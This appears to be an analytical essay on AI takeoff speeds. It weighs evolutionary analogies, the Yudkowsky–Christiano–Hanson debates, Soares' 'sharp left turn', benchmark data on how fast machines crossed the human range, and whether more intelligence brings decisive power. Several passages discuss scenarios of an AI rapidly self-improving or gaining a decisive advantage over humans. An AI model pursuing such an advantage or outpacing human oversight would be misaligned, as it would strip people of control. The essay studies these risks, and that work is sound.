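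He doesn't think brain size was the main change. Organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so if a brain four times as large had been enough to turn an *Australopithecus* into a human, the change would probably have taken much less time. He concludes only that hominids became far more capable without needing, say, a hundred times as much brain, which counts against theories in which every small gain in intelligence requires a huge increase in computing power. He admits that the fourfold growth is very weak evidence of how much ability each additional neuron adds. Among living people, brain size and IQ correlate at only about 0.3, and some people have brains 25% larger than average without being superintelligent.

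Yudkowsky also argues from timing. If each improvement had been much harder to find than the last, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and it didn't. One objection is that selection for intelligence may have strengthened over time, which could hide a growing difficulty. Yudkowsky accepts that it probably did, but he uses a result from population genetics to limit how much this could hide. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading to the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(*N*) ÷ *s* generations to do so, where *N* is the population size.

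In a population of 10,000, a mutation that gives a 1% advantage has a 2% chance of spreading and takes about 1,800 generations to do so. For a 0.1% advantage, the chance falls to 0.2% and the time rises to about 18,000 generations, or some 460,000 years at 25 years per generation. If improvements to the brain had come to give very little advantage, evolution would have nearly stopped producing them.

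This is a good argument against sharply diminishing returns in fitness. It is weaker as an argument about ability, because an individual's fitness depends on its rivals. If the slightly cleverer members of a group got most of the mates, a tiny improvement in thinking could bring many more children even if it didn't help anyone invent anything. Yudkowsky grants that such sexual selection would reduce what the record implies for machines. He also has no scale for measuring the abilities of extinct species, and relies on his impression that brain sizes, tools, campfires and throat shapes suggest steady or mildly accelerating progress.

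He adds that if returns had diminished strongly, other species should have nearly caught up, just as none of the millions of species with poisons has far better poisons than the rest. But humans had close competitors. Neanderthals, whose brains may have been larger than ours, lived until roughly 40,000 years ago. The gap between humans and our nearest living relatives looks wide partly because the species in between are extinct.

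Natural selection improved hominid brains under fairly steady pressure, and the improved brains did not speed up the process. An AI that worked on its own design would get better at that work as it improved. Yudkowsky therefore expects such an AI either to get stuck early or to improve very fast, with only a narrow range of cases in between. This assumes that engineers and AIs face a difficulty curve somewhat like evolution's, though he says the two are almost certainly different.

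### What brain size leaves out

The average human brain has a volume of about 1,350 cubic centimetres, compared with a little under 400 for a chimpanzee's. Suzana Herculano-Houzel argued in *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009) that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. It has about 86 billion neurons, roughly as many as expected for a primate brain of its size. A rodent brain of the same size would have about 12 billion, because rodent species with larger brains have larger neurons, while neuron density stays about the same across primates. Humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, which have an estimated 28 billion.

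Elephants have far more neurons than people. In *The Elephant Brain in Numbers* (2014), Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted 257 billion in an African elephant's brain, which weighed about three times as much as a human's. Almost 98% of them were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex, which is more closely involved in reasoning and planning, had only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with about 16 billion in a human's. The long-finned pilot whale has more cortical neurons than humans, about 37 billion according to a 2014 estimate by Mortensen and colleagues, who used a different counting method.

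No single measure of size therefore accounts for human abilities. This weakens the simplest version of the analogy, in which an AI with a few times more hardware would surpass its predecessor as humans surpass chimpanzees. Developers have repeatedly made much larger increases in computing power between model generations, and none has produced a comparable gap. Yudkowsky's own version, in which better algorithms explain the gap, avoids this problem. But if the crucial change was in the brain's algorithms, brain sizes can't show how large it was, and nobody yet knows how to measure it.

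### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answered the evolutionary argument in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI's effects on the world go from moderate to overwhelming. Christiano expects a slow takeoff, meaning that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This is slow only compared with what Yudkowsky expects, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year.

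In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano (2018) argues that the world should see very powerful AI before it sees incredibly powerful AI. His basic reason is that a worse version of a technology is easier to build, and a slightly worse AGI would have almost as much impact as a better one. He thinks the history of technology supports this well, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

Chimpanzees look like a counterexample, since they are a slightly worse version of a human and have almost none of the impact. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for impact. Chimpanzees need to find food, avoid predators and deal with one another, and skill at technology or at building on others' knowledge barely affects how many offspring they have. Selection also doesn't favour a trait because it would help distant descendants. And it acts mostly on individuals, while passing on knowledge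 helps the group much more than the individual who does it. A fairly simple change that would have made chimpanzees much better at culture might therefore have been available for millions of years without evolution favouring it. Once hominids began to live in ways that rewarded such skills, those skills could improve very quickly.

AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems all along. They will look for and adopt simple changes that make an AI more useful, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise much more smoothly than it did in human evolution.

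Yudkowsky responded to the essay in September 2021 with comments he made while reading it (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He thinks chimpanzees are nearly useless at technology because they are not general enough, whereas the brain that evolved to chip handaxes can also design nuclear plants. He argues that evolution adds only a small number of genes at a time, so some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like design must open up a great many fields at once, whether or not evolution was selecting for that change. Yudkowsky accepts that the path should look somewhat different when designers aim at generality, and he thought GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was already broader than an animal at a comparable stage, though in a shallow way.

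Christiano's reply refutes the claim that AI must jump because humans did. It doesn't show that AI won't jump, because some crucial design change might have no partly effective version that developers could find and sell first. Their disagreement is largely about whether such partial versions exist, and the fossil record can't show whether they do for AI.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo (2020) divided Christiano's reply into two claims. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. He described these estimates as very rough. If the two claims were independent, the chance that both are true would be 15%.

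One of his reasons comes from research on how accurately animals copy each other. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill passes along a chain with an average length of 1 ÷ (1 − *p*). That length is 10 at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95%, and 100 at 99%. Small gains in memory or attention could therefore make culture suddenly worthwhile, in which case evolution didn't miss an easy improvement to chimpanzees.

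Ngo also doubts that AI developers are much better than evolution at noticing what matters. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book criticizing them. Developers may also end up training AI on whatever is easy to measure, hoping that more useful abilities will follow, which is a little like what evolution did. Even so, Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. He points out that Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect much faster change than most people do, and thinks it would be more useful to compare their views with the mainstream than with each other.

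### Why Hanson doubted that one project would pull ahead

The economist Robin Hanson had argued ten years earlier that a sudden takeover by one AI was unlikely. He made the argument in a blog debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for very rapid self-improvement. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that keeps improving a set of tools, using each version to make the next, until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working, and why the same plan should be any more plausible for a small team of AIs.

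Hanson's main historical case is the American engineer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to help people build better computer tools, which was close to UberTool's plan. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. He had a long head start with one of the century's most powerful inventions, but his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thinks that even visiting the future to see modern software wouldn't have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

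Hanson accepts that new ways of living have sometimes given one group an enormous advantage, as when humans displaced chimpanzees. He thinks the benefits of farming and industry were less concentrated, mainly because information leaked more easily between competitors. Yudkowsky describes Hanson as predicting that machine intelligence could make the world economy double in between a month and a year. On Hanson's view, AI could change the world very fast without any one system gaining an advantage over all the others as large as the one humans had over chimpanzees.

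Yudkowsky thinks the speed at which results fed back into further improvement explains why human brains took over and Engelbart's team did not. Engelbart's mouse made his programmers a little more productive, but they still had the same brains. An AI that rewrites the part of itself that does the programming would have much faster feedback. This difference is real, but it doesn't refute Hanson's point about small insights. If better AI depends on thousands of modest discoveries scattered across many companies, fast feedback inside one of them may not be enough.

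In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes Christiano as having taken over the gradualist side from Hanson. Hanson had expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. Alexander notes that Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

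### Whether a system could suddenly generalise

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, uses human evolution to support a more specific prediction, which he calls the "sharp left turn". He expects some team's AI to begin applying its abilities well beyond what it was trained on, and to master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world. He argues that the AI would not need to redesign itself first, since humans outstripped other animals without being able to rewrite their own brains. He calls humans the one real example of intelligence being developed, and says their arrival abruptly changed the trend in measures such as how fast and how high an animal could travel and how much cargo it could carry.

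Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human capability rose suddenly because of a peculiarity in how evolution works. Evolution adjusts genes, and each animal's brain then learns almost from scratch. A brain goes through billions of small learning steps in a lifetime, but most of what it learned is lost when the animal dies, and the genes change only slightly between generations. When people began to pass on what they had learned, each generation could start from the last one's progress, and capability rose sharply. Pope says any process with this structure would show a sudden leap at that point. AI training doesn't discard a lifetime of learning after every small change to the design, so it has no such waste to eliminate.

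This fits the evidence for cumulative culture well. In 2013, Yudkowsky considered a similar objection, that most of the human advantage came from crossing a threshold in communication that nobody can cross twice. He replied that humans may be barely over the threshold, since they pass on knowledge slowly, through speech and writing, while AIs could copy entire skills between themselves and run thousands of identical experts. But he acknowledged that going from no transmission to a little could matter far more than going from a little to nearly perfect.

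Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, thinks Pope explains only part of how knowledge grows. People generate and share ideas, select the good ones, and build on those indefinitely, but Pope's argument is about the sharing. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data from outside. They can tell which ideas make sense and are consistent with each other, and they get better at judging this. Byrnes thinks an AI that could do the same in any field might go far beyond existing human knowledge.

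AlphaGo Zero could rely on the rules of Go for this judging, and an AI working on mathematics can rely on proof-checking software. Nothing comparable exists for military strategy or running a business, so Byrnes thinks an AI would need its own judgment there. When he wrote, he thought publicly available models did not select and accumulate ideas in this way to any significant degree, though he allowed that unreleased models might be starting to.

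Byrnes shows that Pope has ruled out one cause of a sudden leap but not another. He also thinks human evolution is a poor analogy for AI training. His own argument depends on what happens once a system can judge and extend its own ideas, and it relies little on the comparison between humans and chimpanzees.

### How steady improvement can cause a sudden rise

Imagine that an AI makes one improvement to its own design, and that each improvement makes *k* further ones possible in the next round. If *k* is 0.5, the first improvement leads on average to half an improvement, then a quarter, and the process fades out. Now suppose that developers release a series of models, each with a *k* that is 0.1 higher than the last. The total number of improvements after 50 rounds, counting the first, is then:

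| *k* | Total improvements |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 50 |
| 1.1 | 1,164 |
| 1.2 | 45,497 |

The ability represented by *k* rises by the same amount each time, but the output grows very rapidly soon after *k* passes 1. Yudkowsky illustrates this kind of threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. In the reactor, *k* was the average number of neutrons that each neutron led to. Each time the team pulled the control rod out a little further, the neutron count rose and levelled off. When *k* reached 1.0006, the count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down.

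Yudkowsky says he isn't using this to argue that AI will behave like uranium. Fermi had calculated in advance which layer of bricks would take the pile past the threshold, and nobody has a theory of AI that would allow a similar calculation. The table also keeps *k* fixed for all 50 rounds. If the easiest improvements came first, *k* would fall as the AI used them up, and a process that began with *k* above 1 could still die out.

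Human evolution shows that a large rise in capability can follow from a comparatively small change in design. It gives little idea of how often this happens, because there is only one case. Stout and Hecht (2017) find it puzzling that more species have not adopted a strategy as beneficial as human culture, and warn that biology's comparative methods are badly suited to explaining unique events. Edge's *Absolute Brain Size Matters* recommends studying many species across the tree of life, since comparing two can only suggest guesses about how their differences evolved. There is also a selection effect, which Yudkowsky acknowledges. On planets where intelligence never evolved, nobody is there to notice, so its appearance on Earth can't show that it was easy to evolve.

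### The record of AI progress so far

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was about 12 hours, and its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours.

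The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but about every 89 days since 2024. These rates multiply it by 3.6 and about 17 per year, respectively. METR cautions that a correction to its method in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. It also considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks, so it can't say how long the newest models' horizons are. In mid-2026, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimated a doubling time of about four months, which is roughly an eightfold increase per year. The institute's estimate used the length of task that models complete 80% of the time.

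Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has sped up less. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, found that the best score had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year compared with an implied 8 or so earlier. A later Epoch analysis, with data to September 2026, put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The index therefore accelerated once, in 2024, and has risen steadily since, while METR's measure keeps accelerating until its tasks stop being hard enough.

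Neither record contains a jump like the one between chimpanzees and humans, where a single new design far surpasses all its predecessors. This somewhat supports Christiano, who expected progress to look continuous while developers optimise for usefulness. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, who said in 2021 that he expected world economic output to stay on trend until an AI abruptly ended it. In the example of the improving AI, the totals for *k* from 0.7 to 0.9 would also look like ordinary progress. Soares says he might change his mind if AI passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he can't specify those thresholds in advance and hopes to recognise them when they come.

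## How wide the human range is when machines are measured on it

The second main argument for premise 4 starts from the differences between living people. In his lectures, Yudkowsky used to draw a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near its left end. The village idiot and Einstein almost touched, and the line continued far to their right. He explained the drawing in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He argued that people imagine a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other because they normally deal only with other humans. He thought a chimpanzee could not tell the two men apart. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he considered the distance between them tiny "in the space of brain designs".

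When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a 2006 conference, he told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky had admired Hofstadter since childhood and was speechless. He had always pictured fictional minds at that end of the line, such as planet-sized computers, though he admits in the essay that generalising from fiction is a fallacy.

Bostrom used the diagram to make a forecast. He wrote in his book *Superintelligence* (in a passage reproduced on organism.earth) that a dumb person and a clever one have "nearly indistinguishable minds". In his 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, he described AI reaching a mouse's level after many years of hard work, and a chimpanzee's after many more. He expected it to pass the physicist Ed Witten almost immediately after it matched the village idiot.

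The diagram combines two claims. The first, which premise 4 depends on, is that intelligence can go far beyond Einstein's. The second is that the human range is narrow, from which Bostrom infers that AI will cross it quickly. The second claim could be false even if the first is true. It matters for risk because if AI crossed the range quickly, people would have little time to react between an AI that is a poor assistant and one that can outthink them.

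### What the line measures

In the comments on Overcoming Bias, the blog where the essay appeared, Anna Salamon pointed out that the line could measure how much effort it takes to design a mind or how much the mind can accomplish. Chimpanzees are obviously much further from humans than humans are from each other if the line measures design effort, because the genetic differences between the two species took far longer to evolve. She thought this was less obvious if the line measures accomplishment.

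Yudkowsky agreed that these were different scales, but he thought they would give more similar pictures than the commenters expected. He also didn't want the line to measure achievements that people find impressive. If one copy of Einstein is locked in an asylum and an identical copy is free to do physics, they have the same ability, but only the second will change the world.

The diagram therefore merges the effort needed to build a mind, how well it performs tasks, and its consequences in the world. The two Einsteins are identical on the first two and far apart on the third. Two sprinters who finish a hundredth of a second apart perform almost equally well, but only one wins the gold medal. Einstein and the village idiot have brains of nearly the same design, but Einstein can do physics that the village idiot will never understand.

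Katja Grace's group AI Impacts argues that things with similar designs can perform very differently. Runners have similar bodies, but *The range of human intelligence*, a report by the group, notes that the fastest can run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. Mental performance can vary even more. A 1957 study by William Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Everyone measured was already good enough to be in the laboratory or the contest. AI Impacts cautions that learning and non-cognitive skills may account for some of these gaps.

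It suggests that harmful mutations could make people differ widely whether or not brains are hard to improve. New mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection takes time to remove them. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. In the extreme case, a brain-dead person's brain often has much the same architecture as a healthy one, but engineers who had built the equivalent of the first might still be far from building the second.

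This is a strong objection to inferring, from the similarity of human brains, that machines will cross the human range quickly. But it doesn't show that the crossing will be slow, since it leaves open how hard it is for engineers to get from poor to excellent human performance.

### How long machines took

Chess has one of the longest records. Players' Elo ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2882, the highest any human has reached. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the first complete chess program, from 1957, at about 800. The evidence for that figure is poor, but if it is right, programs could match beginners as soon as they could play at all. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but one match did not prove that it was the stronger player overall. In 2006 a program called Rybka reached a rating of 2902, so programs took about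 49 years to cross the human range.

Programs kept improving afterwards, and the best had a rating of 3558 by July 2020. They had gained about 43 points a year on the way from beginner to champion, and gained about 47 a year after that. Ratings from different groups of players are not strictly comparable, but the rate of improvement doesn't seem to have changed much as programs passed the best humans.

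AI took about 38 years to cross the human range in draughts, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*. Go took more than 30 years, Grace (2020) estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, based on programs that were already better than beginners by 1987. For the video game StarCraft, Korzekwa (2020) relies in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* on private conversations with programmers, who thought a program that could beat a new player had been possible since the game came out in 1998. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* covers a form of poker in which the rules limit the size of bets.

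| Task | Starting level | Level reached | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | About 49 |
| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Level with the world champion, 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Better than beginners, by 1987 | Best in the world, 2017 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 20 |
| Limit poker | Above average, 1997 | Unbeatable, 2015 | 18 |
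| Recognising pictures | Untrained person, 2012 | Practised person, 2015 | 3 |

These crossings don't all cover the same part of the human range. The poker figure leaves out everyone of average skill or below. The StarCraft figure excludes the world's best players, and it combines the 1998 game with its sequel, which DeepMind's AlphaStar played in 2018. In draughts, the program Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew with cancer, and it never beat him.

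The short crossing comes from ImageNet, a test in which a program has five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a picture belongs to. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) used five volunteers to represent untrained people, and their median error rate was 19%. A program called AlexNet beat that in 2012 with 15.3%. The best human result, 5.1%, came from a person who had practised on a few hundred pictures, and a program beat that in 2015 with 4.5%. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* sets the levels differently, counting a program as a beginner at about twice the practised person's error rate and as superhuman at half of it. By that measure, the crossing took four years, from 2013 to 2017. It was fast either way, but nobody competes seriously at ImageNet, so the most talented people might do much better than 5.1%.

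Experts at spotting diabetic eye disease in photographs were harder to match. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* describes a 1996 program that detected 88.4% of cases and correctly cleared 83.5% of healthy eyes. Eye doctors averaged 82% and 95%, so the program caught more disease but raised more false alarms. In late 2016, a Google program matched the doctors on both measures. Johnson estimates that progress from just below expert level to expert level took about ten years, though the two programs are 20 years apart.

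### What a chess rating can show

A beginner and a champion are more than 2,000 rating points apart, which sounds like a long way. But as Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, explains, ratings come from players' wins and losses against each other. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

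where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A gap of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, a gap of 400 gives 0.91, and a gap of 800 gives 0.99. Someone rated 1600 should therefore take about 99 points from 100 games against a beginner rated 800, and lose just as heavily to someone rated 2400. The human range has room for about two and a half such steps, so it is wide in the sense that people can beat each other very reliably.

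Equal steps in rating aren't necessarily equal steps in ability. As with Epoch's index, only the differences between ratings matter, so a player rated 2400 is not three times as good as one rated 800. The gap also depends on the format of the contest. Suppose two players are 200 points apart and never draw. The stronger player will win about 76% of games. If they play best-of-three matches instead, and each match counts as one result, the stronger player will win about 85% of matches. That corresponds to a gap of 308 points, although neither player has improved.

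Ratings also can't show how the human range compares with the distance from a mouse to a beginner, because mice don't play chess. Measuring progress in years of development at least uses the same unit for every task, but the number of years depends on the methods used and on how much money, effort and computing power went into the work.

Early chess programs mostly searched through possible sequences of moves. If there are about 30 legal moves in a position, looking one move further ahead without shortcuts takes 30 times as much computation. With computing power doubling every two years, an increase that large would take almost ten years. Human players use their experience to ignore most moves. Some of those 49 years may therefore be due to an inefficient method, and programs using a better one might have crossed the same range much sooner.

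### Alexander's change of mind

Scott Alexander at first accepted the diagram. In his *Superintelligence FAQ*, he gave flatworms 10 points, rats 30, chimpanzees 60, the village idiot 90, the average person 98 and Einstein 100. He reasoned that evolution took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like animals to chimpanzees and about five million to get from chimpanzees to humans, while the step from an average person to Einstein needed only random variation.

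In the FAQ he also pointed to Go. In 1997 the best program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an enormous head start. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in an even game. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's greatest players, by four games to one.

Convinced by Grace's data, Scott Alexander asked in his 2017 Slate Star Codex essay, *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, why computers had taken decades to get from mediocre to brilliant in one field after another when the argument for a narrow human range seemed so sensible. He considered Grace's explanation, harmful mutations, but thought it left the main puzzle unsolved, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seemed immeasurably greater than the gap between an average person and Einstein.

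He then suggested that people might use their brains very inefficiently for tasks like chess. He imagined a child whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She can build a working calculator out of Minecraft blocks, but it will be extremely slow however fast the computer is. Bad chess players might be in her position, while good ones might have found a way to use more of the brain's power. This would make the human range wide at chess but narrower at things the brain evolved to do. Alexander gave driving, which uses vision and coordination, as a counterexample. His impression in 2017 was that self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best. ImageNet fits the theory better, because machines crossed the human range quickly there, although telling similar dog breeds apart takes study as well as good eyesight.

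Another possible explanation was that machines are rarely at a human level in any single ability. A self-driving car might have superhuman reflexes but be very bad at driving on ice, so its overall performance falls in the human range. Alexander thought this was true, but he was surprised that the average fell in that range so often. The uneven abilities of recent language models make this explanation more plausible than it was in 2017, but they don't explain the pattern that surprised him.

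He thought the best explanation for the data was that the human range really is enormous. He imagined a scale on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. On this scale, humans are so far above other animals that a person could be much less clever than Einstein and still much cleverer than any chimpanzee.

Alexander's two scales both put 30 points between the chimpanzee and the village idiot. If AI gained one point a year, it would take 30 years to cover that distance on either scale. It would then take another 10 years to reach Einstein on the first scale and another 150 on the second. Alexander made up both sets of numbers, so we can't use them to tell which scale is right, but they show how much the forecast depends on the choice.

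He saw good and bad news in the second scale. AI would take a long time to cross the human range if it improved steadily. But evolution would have produced a huge increase in intelligence in a short time, which suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up once a mind has enough of it. He compared this to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding hydrogen. A wide human range therefore does little to reassure us about how far AI might eventually go.

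### Faster crossings in mathematics

In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), Hendrycks and colleagues tested language models on problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model solved about 7%. A computer science doctoral student who did not especially like mathematics solved about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 90%.

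Three years later, two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 out of 42 on the 2024 Olympiad's problems, one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and some solutions took days. In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35, just enough for gold, working in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. Some teenage contestants still scored higher. Machines had gone from well below the doctoral student to gold-medal standard in about four years, though on different tests.

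Tier 4 is the hardest tier of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark and consists of research-level problems. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

The first score comes from a set of 50 problems and the second from a corrected set of 43. Epoch published the corrected set in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026), as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Errors could have lowered the early score, but probably not by much. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a model that scored 5% overall would have scored less than 9% on the rest.

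The increase took about 14 months, but it doesn't show that a machine crossed the whole human range. Most people would score nothing on Tier 4, so the test covers only the very top of that range and perhaps some ability beyond it. Go programs also moved through the top of the range quickly, after decades of slower progress. A percentage is no better than a chess rating as a measure of distance. If all the problems in a test are about equally hard, a fairly small improvement can take a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

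Yudkowsky has since agreed, in a post on X, that he underestimated the distance from the village idiot to Einstein. He added that it had still been less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey, which would be about five years, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024. Five years is far longer than the moments in Bostrom's talk, but it is a much smaller share of the total than in chess, where the human range took up 49 of the 63 years from 1957 to 2020.

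The human range was therefore wide in chess, draughts, Go and StarCraft, and probably in poker, where machines took 18 years to cross just the upper part of it. It was narrow for recognising pictures, at least between untrained and practised people, and machines seem to have crossed it in a few years in competition mathematics. Crossings that began after 2010 were much faster than those that began in the 1950s.

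But the comparison is biased towards short crossings. Any crossing of the human range that began in 2012 and is already over must have taken less than 15 years, while the slow ones are still under way and have no final duration. Manual dexterity, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel still counted as hard for AI, may be one of the slow ones. When AI Impacts analysed the human range, it had the impression that robots were at its slow, fumbling end for some tasks.

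## How much power more intelligence brings

Premise 5 of the species-level argument is that people who underestimate how far machines could surpass humans in intelligence will also underestimate AI's effects. That is true only if greater intelligence would bring much more power. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, doubts that it would. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), he reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and objected to its assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

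Bostrom pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans spectacular power over the physical world. Davis answers that a much larger increase came earlier and had no such effect. A chimpanzee's brain is roughly a thousand times as large as a mouse's, while a human's is only about three and a half times as large as a chimpanzee's. Yet chimpanzees have not remade the world any more than mice have. Bostrom expects AI to be to people what people are to mice, and Davis asks what would follow if AI were more like what an elephant is to a mouse.

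Davis is right that power has not risen steadily with brain size, but the same record fits a threshold that humans have crossed and other animals have not. An AI that could design tools and learn from written records would have crossed it too. Elephants and mice can do neither, so the relation between them is a poor model for the one between AI and people. If there is no second threshold, an AI somewhat smarter than people might differ from them only as one technological society differs from another, though that difference can be decisive.

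In MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015), Rob Bensinger argues that Davis's review attributes stronger claims to Bostrom than Bostrom made. Humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees without being all-powerful, and an AI would need only a similar advantage over humans. Bensinger also expects the gap between AI and humans to be larger than the one between elephants and mice, and different in kind. Engineers could edit an AI, copy it, enlarge its memory and let its copies share what they learn. Evolution would have trouble producing any of these features, so their absence from nature is little evidence about what engineers can do.

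Part of the dispute is about what "intelligence" means. Bensinger observes that if the word already means a kind of power, it follows trivially that more intelligence brings more power. He is content to use it for the kind of power that doesn't depend on physical strength or particular surroundings. This definition protects the claim but makes intelligence harder to measure. An AI's scores in mathematics or coding would no longer show how intelligent it is in this sense, because someone would first have to find out what it can get done.

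### A century of thought in an hour

Bostrom's book suggests that AI could surpass humans partly by thinking faster. Davis replies that "all that running faster does is to save you time". If one machine runs ten times as fast as another, the slower one can still do everything the faster one can, given ten times as long.

Bensinger answers that saving time is exactly the ability that worries Bostrom. He quotes Bostrom's estimate that a speed-up of at least a million times over the human brain is physically possible. Light travels more than a million times faster than signals between neurons, and transistors switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire. At that speed, an hour would allow a million hours of thought, or about 114 years, which Bensinger rounds to 115. A day would allow about 2,700 years of thought, and three months about 250,000. Bensinger imagines a community of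 AI scientists whose only advantage over human scientists is speed, and concludes that they could make advances within days that would have taken people tens of thousands of years.

The arithmetic is correct, but the factor of a million compares the speeds of components. A chip may need a great many operations to do what a brain does with billions of neurons working at once, so the ratio doesn't predict how fast a machine will think.

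Davis's point about waiting holds only if nothing is lost in the meantime. A slow chess player might find the same move as a fast one and still lose by running out of time. The slower side doesn't get ten times as long in a war, a market or a race to fix a security flaw before somebody exploits it.

A more serious problem for Bensinger's calculation is that it counts only thought. Scientists also wait for cells to grow, for equipment to arrive, and for other people to answer them. Suppose that thinking takes up a share *f* of a project's time and becomes *s* times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then becomes

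1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times faster. For three kinds of project, the result is:

| Share of time spent thinking | Thought 10 times faster | Thought 100 times faster | Thought a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If thinking became a million times faster, a ten-year project that is 90% thinking would still take a year. The nine years of thought would shrink to less than five minutes, but the year of experiments would remain. A hundredfold increase in the speed of thought would already make the project 9.2 times faster, and the remaining ten-thousandfold increase would raise that only to 10.

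Bensinger concedes in a footnote that if a breakthrough requires a huge new particle accelerator, building it may take longer than the thinking, and people would then find it easier to monitor and regulate the AI's progress. But he argues that counting on such obstacles would be rash. The table also assumes that fast thinkers would run the same experiments in the same order as slow ones. They might work out which ones to skip, or run more at once. If that halved the waiting time in the second project, the limit would rise from 10 to 20.

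Bensinger and Davis also each imagine a time traveller. Bensinger's goes back a thousand years with all the modern knowledge and technology he wants, and could conceivably become dominant in wealth and power. Davis told Robert Long in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019) that if a genius from 2019 were sent to a Neolithic village, the villagers could kill him however much he knew.

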